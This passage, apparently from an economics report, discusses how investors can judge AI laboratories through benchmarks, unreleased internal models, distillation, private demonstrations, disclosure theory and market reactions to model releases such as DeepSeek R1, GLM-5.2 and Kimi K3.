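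### Best attempts and consistent performance

A score can be accurate and still not measure what a customer needs to know. Most tests measure how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, and some count a success if any of several attempts works. A company that wants to automate its invoices cares whether the model succeeds every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants.

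Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and twenty in a row 54% of the time. But the stricter measure also shows differences between models that the ordinary one misses. The five leaders were within 2 points of each other on single attempts but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

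The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result matters less to a customer who works only with text. The visual weakness looks real, since *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found that models consistently struggled with images that people read easily. The exam doesn't seem to favour Google, whose researchers made it. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that another company's model came first.

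### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

An investor in a laboratory is mostly paying for models that do not exist yet or that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. A released model sets only a lower bound on what the laboratory can do. Suppose one laboratory's released model scores 80 and another's scores 78. If their best internal models would score 82 and 88 respectively, the public ranking puts the laboratories in the wrong order, even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

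In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* gave outsiders an unusual view of such a gap by describing an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than the company's flagship, Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic used both models heavily for programming, for longer tasks with little supervision and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

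The size of the gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Lü (2026) reported results from CoBench, an internal test of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research, in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85%. On a broader index combining many tests, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error.

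*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) equated those 1.5 points with about a month of progress but suggested that the index understated the lead, since Anthropic may have trained Model 2 for internal work and neglected general skills. Mowshowitz guessed that the model was several releases ahead for internal purposes. Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. If Anthropic has trouble measuring its own lead, outsiders who see only its released models will have more trouble.

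On CoBench, the earlier Mythos Preview solved 54.8% of the problems, more than its successor, Mythos 5. A newer model can be worse for the purpose that interests an investor in AI research, even if it is better for most others.

A public release shows only the minimum a laboratory can do. Releases are still useful for comparing laboratories if every laboratory holds back about as much, since the public ranking then matches the private one. That seems unlikely, because a stronger laboratory faces greater risks from misuse and copying and gains more from using its best model for its own research. If the strongest laboratories hold back the most, public rankings understate their lead.

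Anthropic disclosed Model 2 about two months before its expected share sale, and Lü read this as a message to the capital markets that the company was still at the frontier. Outsiders could not test the model, so the disclosure was much weaker evidence than a release. The same report included admissions that a company would be unlikely to advertise. For almost a year, for example, an internal setting had switched off a filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 contractors. These admissions make the rest of the report easier to believe, but Lü thought Anthropic was using the risks themselves as evidence of its models' power, which would make the admissions part of the sales pitch.

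### Distillation

A release can also make a laboratory look stronger than it is. To give a model a new ability, a laboratory normally has to find out which data and training methods produce it, and most of its experiments fail. A follower can avoid much of this work by distillation, which means sending a leading model thousands of tasks, keeping the good answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones.

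The follower still has to pay for the answers and for training, and it needs a reasonably good model to start with. But it saves on research, which is what investors would like to measure.

Suppose the leader's model scores 90, while the follower's own methods would produce one that scores 65. By training on the leader's answers, the follower closes three-fifths of the gap and releases a model that scores 80. Another laboratory has reached 80 through its own research. If the two models do the same work at the same price, customers have no reason to prefer either. But the laboratories will probably differ in what they can build next, and an investor who cares about that difference can't see it in identical scores. In the signalling model, imitation this cheap leads to pooling.

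The follower also depends on the leader's release policy. If the leader blocks the follower's account, or keeps its next model internal as Anthropic did with Model 2, the follower has no new answers to copy and must improve at its own pace. Its past releases are then a poor guide to its future ones.

Close competition does not prove that a laboratory has copied anyone. On the day Anthropic published its report, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that, by Lü's account, came close to Claude Fable 5 in programming. An investor cannot tell from scores how much of such a result comes from the laboratory's own research. A better clue is whether the laboratory has ever been first to a new ability, since a laboratory that copies a rival's answers is unlikely to develop an ability before the rival does. This clue favours laboratories that are already ahead and is of little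 help in judging a young one that has had no time to lead.

### What better tests and longer use can correct

Defenders of public evidence accept many of these criticisms but say the remedy is better testing. Singh and colleagues largely agree. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, they called large-scale evaluation by users a valuable signal when "done right".

Private questions are the obvious defence against contamination. OpenAI recommends tests with unpublished tasks written by experts, and Humanity's First Exam released only about a fifth of its questions. But when a tester sends private questions to a model on the laboratory's own servers, the laboratory can record them. Testers can avoid this only if they have the weights and run the model themselves. Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public,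 but they can't inspect a hidden test and have to trust whoever wrote it, much as they would a paid certifier.

Using many evaluators reduces the effect of luck and of any one test's quirks. If nine tests have independent errors of the same size, their average has an error a third as large. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current index and 14 retired ones, so a laboratory that tunes its model to one test gains little and may lose that gain when the test is retired. But averaging does not remove an error that all the tests share. If every model has seen the same public code, nine programming tests drawn from that code will all overstate the models' ability.

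Even an independent evaluator can make mistakes. Artificial Analysis at first marked some of the Llama 4 models' multiple-choice answers as incorrect because of how they were phrased. When it began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A", the score of the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43. Investors who saw only the first score would have considerably underestimated the model.

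Months of paid use are a better check on reliability than any of these tests. A model tuned to win votes will still lose customers if it makes mistakes in their work. But usage data takes months to gather, and habit distorts it. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes work by Andrey Fradkin and colleagues on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it drew demand mostly from Claude Sonnet 3.5, and other companies' models lost little or no demand immediately. Older models often kept their users.

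A rival can therefore release a better model and take few customers from the leader for some time. Price also affects which models customers use. Lü cited data from the payments company Ramp in which Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of American businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, because they used cheaper ones for much of their work. An investor who judged Fable 5 by its share of spending would have underrated it.

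Private test questions, more evaluators and years of customer use all give a more accurate picture of a released model, but they do little to help outsiders judge unreleased ones, such as Model 2. Time helps a little with distillation, since a follower that loses access to the leader's answers should start to fall behind, but an early investor may have held the shares for a year or two by then.

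## The case that private evidence can replace a release

An investor who wants to know about an unreleased model could ask to try it. A laboratory that needs only a few large backers could let each of them test its best model under a confidentiality agreement and never release it. Private testing would save most of the computing cost of a release and largely avoid the risks of distillation and misuse.

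A developer may need to convince only a few backers. The cornerstone investors in Anthropic's listing included at least seven large technology companies, and such companies have engineers who can test a model properly. Inventors seeking money for an idea face a similar choice, since explaining the idea may give it away, and economists have studied their problem since the 1960s.

### Arrow's paradox

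Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose a laboratory has found a way to train models at half the usual cost. A cloud company that builds its own models would pay a great deal for the method, but only if it knew the method worked. Once the laboratory has explained the method, the company can use it without paying.

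Arrow's information paradox disappears if the seller keeps legal rights over how others use the information. Arrow thought the law could protect these rights only partly, because people change employers and because using an idea tends to reveal it. Buyers who cannot inspect the information may pay the average value of similar information in the past. A strong laboratory would then receive the average price it was trying to avoid.

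Arrow's problem is more serious for training methods than for the abilities of a finished model. An investor who gives an unreleased model a hundred hard tasks learns how good it is but little about how the laboratory made it. The investor is also buying shares in the laboratory, so it does not need to own the method, and most funds could not use it anyway. AI laboratories are therefore better placed than an inventor who has only an idea to show.

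But an investor may need to see training records as well as a demonstration to judge how good the next model will be, or how much the current one was trained on a rival model's answers. Training records are much more useful to a competitor than a demonstration is, and some investors are competitors. Google and Microsoft, for example, both build their own models and have both bought shares in Anthropic. A venture fund may also own part of a competing laboratory.

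### When investors and rivals hear the same news

*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studies firms that compete in research and can inform investors only in ways that also help their rivals. An earlier version (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980) describes a firm that needs to sell shares to pay for its research. If investors don't know how good the firm's prospects are, it has to sell the shares for less than they are worth, but it can't explain its prospects to investors without explaining them to competitors too.

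In the model's equilibrium, the firm publishes part of what it knows. Investors infer that it knows more than it published and provide capital on better terms. Rivals use the published information and become more likely to succeed, which the firm accepts in exchange for the better terms.

Suppose a strong laboratory needs to raise $2 billion. With the money it would be worth $10 billion, while a weak laboratory would be worth $4 billion. If the strong laboratory published enough of its methods to prove its strength, it would help rivals and reduce its own value by $1 billion.

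| What the laboratory does | Value once funded | Share sold for $2 billion | Left for its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, and investors assume it is weak | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Publishes some of its methods | 9 | 2/9 | 7 |
| Convinces investors privately | 10 | 1/5 | 8 |

*Values in billions of dollars.*

Publishing is better than silence here unless it costs the laboratory more than $3 billion. Private evidence is better still, but Bhattacharya and Ritter's assumptions rule it out. Those assumptions suit a company selling shares to the general public better than a laboratory with three backers who have all signed confidentiality agreements. The case for private evidence depends largely on this difference.

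The advantage shrinks as the number of backers grows. If each backer independently has a 5% chance of leaking what it saw, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with three backers and 64% with twenty.

### Revealing part of an idea

Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, examined a harder case in which the investors are themselves the people who might take the idea. A seller has know-how that no law protects, and two rival firms want it. A firm makes a profit of Π if it alone succeeds in developing a product. If both succeed, competition leaves them with nothing. Each firm has a chance α of succeeding unaided, and the seller's full know-how would raise this chance to θ. Only the seller knows θ. The sale has three steps:

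1. The seller reveals some know-how to both firms, enough to raise each one's chance of success to *r*. They can use it without paying.
2. Each firm offers a contract. It can pay the seller if the firm makes its profit and charge the seller if it doesn't, but the charge can't exceed the seller's wealth, *L*. The contract can depend only on profits, because a court could not establish who supplied which idea.
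3. The seller accepts one contract and reveals the remaining know-how to that firm alone.

When *L* is less than αΠ, an equilibrium exists in which the seller reveals

*r* = *L*/Π + (1 − *L*/(αΠ))θ

and expects to earn (θ − *r*)Π. Suppose Π is $10 billion, α is 20%, θ is 60% and the seller can put $1 billion at risk. It reveals enough to raise both firms' chances to 40% and expects to earn $2 billion. The contract pays it about $7.3 billion if its partner succeeds alone, which has a 36% chance of happening, and costs it $1 billion otherwise.

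A seller with less know-how could pretend to have as much as this one. If its know-how could raise a firm's chance of success only to 40%, it would have to reveal all of it at the start, leaving nothing to give its partner. The partner would then have a 24% chance of being the only firm to succeed, and the seller would expect to earn $1 billion. It would earn the same by revealing the smaller amount the equilibrium prescribes for it, so it gains nothing by pretending.

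The outcome depends heavily on how much money the seller puts at risk. With $500 million instead of $1 billion, the better seller has to raise both firms' chances to 50% and expects only $1 billion. With no money at risk, it has to reveal everything and earns nothing. Anton and Yao suggest that an inventor who has spent everything on research may be better off finding a venture capitalist before approaching a buyer. A young laboratory may similarly need backing from a fund before it negotiates with a cloud provider that also builds models. Its founders could also put their own wealth at risk by taking low salaries and shares that pay off only if later models succeed.

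In this model, a seller proves nothing by revealing know-how that the firms already have, because a seller with nothing to offer could reveal it too. A laboratory likewise proves little by privately demonstrating abilities already available in free models.

Anton and Yao then let the seller approach one firm privately. In the example, the seller still expects $2 billion. The chosen firm expects $2.8 billion, compared with $1.6 billion when both firms hear the idea, and the other firm's expected profit falls from $1.6 billion to $0.8 billion. The chosen firm therefore gets all of the benefit of secrecy. This is because Anton and Yao assume that the firm has all the bargaining power, and a seller with more power would probably get a share.

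The chosen firm pays the seller because the seller could turn down its offer and reveal the know-how to both firms, which would then compete. A threat to approach the second firm privately would be weaker, since that firm would offer less for know-how its rival had partly seen. A laboratory can make the stronger threat without releasing its model to the public, but it needs another serious bidder. If only one cloud provider can supply enough computing power, the laboratory may convince that provider with a private demonstration and still get a poor offer.

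Anton and Yao summarise a 1994 model in which the seller reveals everything to one firm and can still demand payment, because it could sell the same idea to a competitor. This works better for sellers with little money, so a poor laboratory has some bargaining power even after it has revealed its secret. Both models describe the sale of know-how, whereas a laboratory that sells shares keeps its know-how and its staff. The models therefore apply most directly to backers that could use what they learn in their own AI models.

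### Why strong laboratories may stay silent

Laboratories that rely on private evidence appear to everyone else to have disclosed nothing. The simple unravelling argument implies that investors should assume the worst about them. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that this inference fails when disclosure is expensive, because a fairly good firm may decide that a better valuation isn't worth the cost.

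Suppose laboratories' quality ranges from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and that disclosure costs *c*. A laboratory of quality *q* is worth *q* − *c* if it discloses. If every laboratory below some level *t* stays silent, investors value the silent ones at their average, *t*/2. A laboratory exactly at *t* is indifferent between the two, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If a public release costs 4, every laboratory with quality below 8 stays silent, and investors value them all at 4. If a private showing costs 0.5, only laboratories with quality below 1 stay silent. A laboratory of quality 6 would not release publicly, because it would be worth 2 after the cost of the release and 4 if it stayed silent. It would pay for a private showing, which would leave it worth 5.5.

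Private showings also waste less money than releases in this example, even though many more laboratories use them. One laboratory in five would pay 4 for a release, an average of 0.8 across all laboratories. Nine in ten would pay 0.5 for a private showing, an average of 0.45.

Verrecchia's result explains only why below-average and moderately good laboratories stay silent. If disclosure costs the best laboratories more than others, they may stay silent too. Suppose disclosure costs 0.5 for most laboratories, but those worth more than 9 never disclose because their models are too dangerous or too easy to copy. Investors now value silent laboratories more highly, so more of the weak ones stay silent. The threshold for disclosure rises to 4, and silent laboratories are worth 3.5 on average. One in five of them is in the top tenth of all laboratories. Investors who had seen only public evidence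 and knew nothing else about its maker would have valued the withheld Claude Mythos Preview in roughly this way.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even facts that would not help a competitor, such as a forecast of annual earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news. A laboratory that has published no test results may be hiding bad ones, or it may still be training the model.

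If the range of quality is the same, disclosure has no cost, and three in four laboratories have test results, the equilibrium threshold for publishing them is 3.33. Half of the silent laboratories have no results yet, and their average quality is 5. The other half are hiding results that average 1.67. Investors value every silent laboratory at 3.33, the average of the two groups, so a laboratory with results just below that level has no reason to publish them.

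A private backer can often find out whether a training run has finished by asking the laboratory and reading its records. If the run has finished and the laboratory still refuses to show the model, the backer has good reason to suspect a weak result. The public can't make this inference because it doesn't know whether there was a model to show.

### How far a backer's money convinces others

Private evidence convinces only the people who saw it, and most laboratories later need money from people who didn't. The first backer can describe what it saw, but it wants its shares to rise in value, so later investors have little reason to trust its praise. Its decision to invest is better evidence, because it loses money if the laboratory turns out to be weak.

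Suppose the backer buys a tenth of the laboratory for $900 million, valuing it at $9 billion. The backer gains $100 million if the laboratory is strong and worth $10 billion, but loses $500 million if it is weak and worth $4 billion. The purchase makes sense only if the backer thinks the chance that the laboratory is strong is at least five in six. At a valuation of $5 billion, a chance of one in six would be enough. Later investors should therefore consider the price as carefully as the backer's reputation.

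They should also check whether the backer could lose that $500 million. Venture investors often have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If someone bought the weak laboratory for $4 billion, a backer with that right could recover its full $900 million. A backer that can sell early also takes less risk. If it can sell more than five-sixths of its shares at a $10 billion valuation before anyone discovers that the laboratory is weak, it still makes a profit.

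A supplier may also get its money back through sales to the laboratory. If the laboratory spends the $900 million on a chipmaker's products, and the chipmaker earns 60 cents on each dollar of extra sales, the chipmaker makes $540 million. That more than covers its loss on the shares, so it might invest in a laboratory it knew to be weak. Later investors have to consider this possibility when a chipmaker backs an unproven laboratory, as Nvidia did with Safe Superintelligence.

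An investment is most convincing as evidence when the investor tested the model thoroughly, paid a high price, must hold the shares for years and earns nothing else from the deal. Even then, it shows only the investor's overall judgment of the model. A cloud customer can't learn from the share price how often the model makes mistakes in accounting.

Several backers may not be much stronger evidence than one, because they may be copying each other. Suppose investors can buy at a valuation of $7 billion, which is worthwhile if the laboratory is more likely to be strong than weak. Strong and weak are equally likely at first, and each investor forms an impression that is right two times in three. The first two have favourable impressions and invest. The third has an unfavourable impression but assumes that the first two invested because theirs were favourable. Together, the three impressions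 imply a two-thirds chance that the laboratory is strong, so the third invests as well.

The fourth investor is in the same position and also invests, whatever its own impression. Economists call this an information cascade. A list of ten backers may reflect only the impressions of the first two. If the laboratory is weak, there is a one in nine chance that both were wrong.

A rising price can prevent this. After two favourable impressions, the laboratory is worth $8.8 billion on average. A third investor that has to pay that much will invest only if its own impression is favourable, so others can again learn something new from its decision. Herding is therefore a greater danger within a funding round, where everyone usually pays the same price, than between rounds. Later investors can also ask which backers tested the model themselves.

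A laboratory that convinces only some of its potential investors may lower its own price. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models the sale of a firm by auction, in which each bidder has some chance of discovering whether the firm has received information. The firm withholds less when bidders are more likely to discover this. But a small increase in that likelihood reduces the expected price when few bidders are likely to know, and raises it only when many are.

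The reason is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for something of uncertain value has often overestimated it. Bidders who fear that others know more protect themselves by offering less. Dye's bidders learn only whether information exists, so the result does not directly cover a private test of a model. But it suggests that a laboratory planning to sell shares to many investors should be careful about informing just one or two of them.

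Evidence from ordinary companies largely supports wider disclosure. Knowledge at Wharton summarised research by Itay Goldstein, Shijie Yang and Luo Zuo on the introduction of EDGAR, the US regulator's online database of company filings. Wider access to filings reduced companies' cost of capital and increased their investment, but investors also gathered less information of their own. If AI investors behaved the same way, public releases would let laboratories raise money more cheaply, but fewer backers would do the careful private testing that makes their investments worth following.

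## How financial markets respond to model releases

Private tests leave little public record, but a release has a known date, and shares and bonds have prices on that date. If investors learn something new from a release, prices should change when it comes out.

Share prices may move after a good model release because the model shows that its laboratory is stronger than investors thought, because it is bad news for rivals, or because it changes what investors expect of the whole industry, such as how many chips it will need. Until Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the leading American laboratories were either private or part of much larger companies such as Google, so most researchers have measured how releases affect rivals, chipmakers and the wider economy. The most direct evidence of how a release affects the laboratory behind it comes from China. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong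 Kong, and the press has reported a series of valuations for Moonshot AI.

### How an event study works

In an event study, researchers compare an asset's price just before and just after an event, and usually subtract the change they would have expected without the event. For example, a share that normally moves one and a half times as much as the market would be expected to fall 3% when the market falls 2%. If it falls 10% instead, the unexplained part is 7 percentage points. Averaging over many events reduces the influence of unrelated news.

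This method measures how much a release surprises investors. Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that a laboratory's next model will be strong. They value the laboratory at $10 billion if it is and $4 billion if it isn't, so the laboratory is worth $8.8 billion before the release. A strong model raises that by 14%, and a weak one lowers it by 55%. The most likely result is therefore a modest rise, even though the release settles whether the model is strong. Across many such laboratories the average change is zero, because four gains of $1.2 billion cancel one loss of $4.8 billion. An average over all releases therefore shows only whether releases tend to surprise investors in one direction. To find out whether investors learn from releases, researchers have to separate the good news from the bad.

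There have also been few major releases, so an average market move around them could easily be due to chance. Suppose a bond yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Over 31 trading days it will typically drift by about 33 basis points. The average change over 30 separate periods of that length will have a standard error of about 6 basis points, so an average fall of 10 could easily be luck.

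A window of two or three days would contain much less noise, but it would miss news that leaks early or that investors absorb slowly. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Long windows also overlap when two laboratories release models a week apart, and researchers can then separate the effects only by making assumptions, for example that the effects add up.

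### Government bonds

In the best-known study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds, which have no direct connection with any AI company. They reasoned that if investors expect AI to transform the economy, releases should affect even these bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

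Long-term yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This is puzzling because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so in simple models the prospect of rapid growth raises interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. For instance, the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of them, or faster growth may make government debt safer.

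The study checked in two ways whether chance could explain the falls. First, it replaced the real release dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times. Then it kept the real dates and shifted the history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second check allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other, but it meant leaving out releases after early July 2025. The study also split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier (17 releases) or later (13).

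| Releases | Trading days each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

*Probability of changes at least this large if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.*

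Correcting for the choice between two windows doubles the smaller p-value in each pair. The random-date check then gives a p-value of 0.078 for all 30 releases, which is only suggestive, and 0.014 for the 17 with good news.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested directly whether yields fell more when forecasters moved their date further forward, because a clear result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Yields did fall more in the shorter window, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for ten-year bonds, but in the longer window the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance.

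It is harder to explain why yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders had tried some of the models by then, but it seems unlikely that a few groups of testers moved the market for US government debt. Other news may have contributed. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The pattern holds when any single date is left out, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant.

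The results depend even more on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many more open-weight models to an earlier version of the sample, giving 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Thirty-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The rise is less certain than the fall, and in some checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

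Nobody has a convincing explanation for the contrast. Open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest in AI of their own, which would push rates up. The two kinds of release may also have coincided with different economic news. Björkegren found no consistent difference between models with high and low Chatbot Arena scores, or between those close to the leader and those far behind, so bond investors do not seem to be responding to how highly a model ranks.

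### Shares in companies exposed to AI

The average response of share prices to model releases is hard to detect, although share prices ought to be more informative about AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Björkegren found hints that technology shares did worse around open releases than closed ones, mainly in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

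Comparing companies with each other can give a clearer result. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records of its customers' AI use to measure how strongly each American company's shares moved with growth in AI use. It then compares the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around model releases, counting releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as frontier releases.

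| Releases | Number | Difference in return | *t* | After adjustment | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 29 | 1.73% | 3.31 | 0.93% | 1.80 |
| Other | 36 | 0.98% | 2.60 | 0.25% | 0.72 |

*Return on the most exposed companies minus return on the least exposed, from the release day to five trading days later. A* t *value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. The adjustment removes the effects of six factors that commonly drive share returns.*

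The most exposed companies did better after both kinds of release. After the adjustment, the result for frontier releases is only marginally significant, and the result for the other kind disappears. Neither the raw nor the adjusted gap between the two groups of releases is good evidence that frontier releases matter more. The raw gap is 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.65 if the groups are independent, so chance could easily account for it.

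The grouping also depends on who made a model rather than how good it was. Llama 4 counts as frontier, although LMArena ranked its released version 32nd, and xAI's Grok 4 does not. Most of the exposed companies are not AI developers. The most exposed in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which helps mobile app makers with advertising. Borri and colleagues have found some evidence that releases change investors' views of who will gain from AI, but very little about how investors judge the laboratory that released the model.

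Exposed companies also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole period. Investors seem to learn about AI from many sources, including releases.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases coincided with much larger price changes than these averages. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared the price changes around each release.

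| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |

*Closing price on the first day to closing price on the last.*

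The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, and it cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported that the final training of R1's base model had cost only about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Nvidia's shares fell on the prospect that the industry might need far fewer chips if good models were that cheap to make and run.

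Anyone could check R1's price and abilities, but investors could not verify what DeepSeek said it had spent, and some analysts doubted the figure. The largest market reaction to any release therefore rested partly on an unverified claim. The conclusion investors drew from it also looks wrong in hindsight. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, as cheaper models led people to use more AI.

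R1 had been available for a week before Nvidia's share price fell, and DeepSeek had published the training cost in December. According to Taboga, prices moved only after figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. Investors may therefore not act on a release until somebody has tested the model and others have noticed. A study with a two-day window around January 20 would have missed the reaction.

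Markets reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its index within a day, which may have sped up the reaction, and investors remembered R1. K3 was not especially cheap. Running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Taboga argues that investors therefore saw the release as adding another strong supplier. That was worst for companies that sold similar models and had few other sources of revenue. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved much less.

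Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as effects of the releases. Both releases came during an earnings season, and the July window also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. These events could have made the falls larger or smaller. They might well explain the S&P 500's 1.5% fall, but they are a poor explanation for Zhipu losing 35% in two trading days while Alibaba lost less than 1%, so K3 probably caused most of Zhipu's fall. However, Zhipu's shares had also risen steeply in the preceding weeks, and after such a rise even moderately bad news can cause a large fall.

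### Zhipu's shares after its own releases

Much of that rise had followed the release of Zhipu's own model. On June 15, 2026, Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to all subscribers to its programming service, and TMTPost's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%* reported its shares up 37% during the day. Zhipu published the weights on June 17. The shares gained 12.6% that day and 26.1% the next, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026), or 42% over the two days.

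These are huge movements for a product launch, but GLM-5.2 was not the only news. US export controls had just hit Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Zhipu was well placed to pick up the programmers who had relied on them, since its subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). On the day Zhipu published the weights, the Chinese regulator's website also showed progress towards a second listing in Shanghai. Some of the gain may have been a recovery, since Caixin had reported on June 12 that Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares had almost halved in two weeks as the date approached when early investors could sell.

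MiniMax is a rough comparison for Zhipu because it faced many of the same conditions. On June 15, when Zhipu was up 37%, MiniMax was up only 2%. General enthusiasm for Chinese AI cannot explain the 35-point gap. However, the gap doesn't measure the value of GLM-5.2, because a strong model from Zhipu would be bad news for MiniMax and would widen the gap, and Zhipu may have been the better substitute for Claude.

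A week later, on June 22, Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) connected this with the model's second place on Code Arena, a programming leaderboard. But Zhipu was up 15.8% that morning and MiniMax was up 13.8%, according to iFeng's *港股人工智能表现居前 智谱盘中涨超40%市值破万亿港元* (2026). This time, most of Zhipu's gain that day probably came from news about the whole sector, or at least about Chinese laboratories.

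GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked model available on Code Arena partly because the US government had removed access to Fable 5, which ranked first. GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models lasted about four weeks, until K3 appeared. Investors do seem to pay for a high rank, but a laboratory can lose it suddenly.

Evidence that appears after a release can also move the share price, though the one clear example is a much smaller move. Zhipu's shares rose just over 5% on October 5. JRJ's *智谱股价涨超5% GLM-5.3海外走红* (2026) pointed to an announcement by Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, that the newer GLM-5.3 had the best score of any open-weight model on Cursor's own test. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the news was about how outsiders judged a model already on sale.

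### Moonshot's valuation before and after Kimi K3

Moonshot has no listed shares, so its valuation is visible only when it raises money, and the reported figures come largely from unnamed sources. Those figures rose very quickly in 2026.

| Date | Stage | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Round completed | $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | Round completed | $20 billion |
| June 8 | New round opened | $30 billion before new money |
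| July 16 | Kimi K3 released | |
| By July 29 | Round completed | $35 billion including new money |
| Late July | Next round in preparation | $50 billion before new money |

TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) reported the $30 billion figure more than five weeks before K3's launch. By then Moonshot was already asking investors to value it at about seven times its valuation at the end of 2025. These dates don't support the claim in Wallstreetcn's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值* that K3 was the main force behind the rise.

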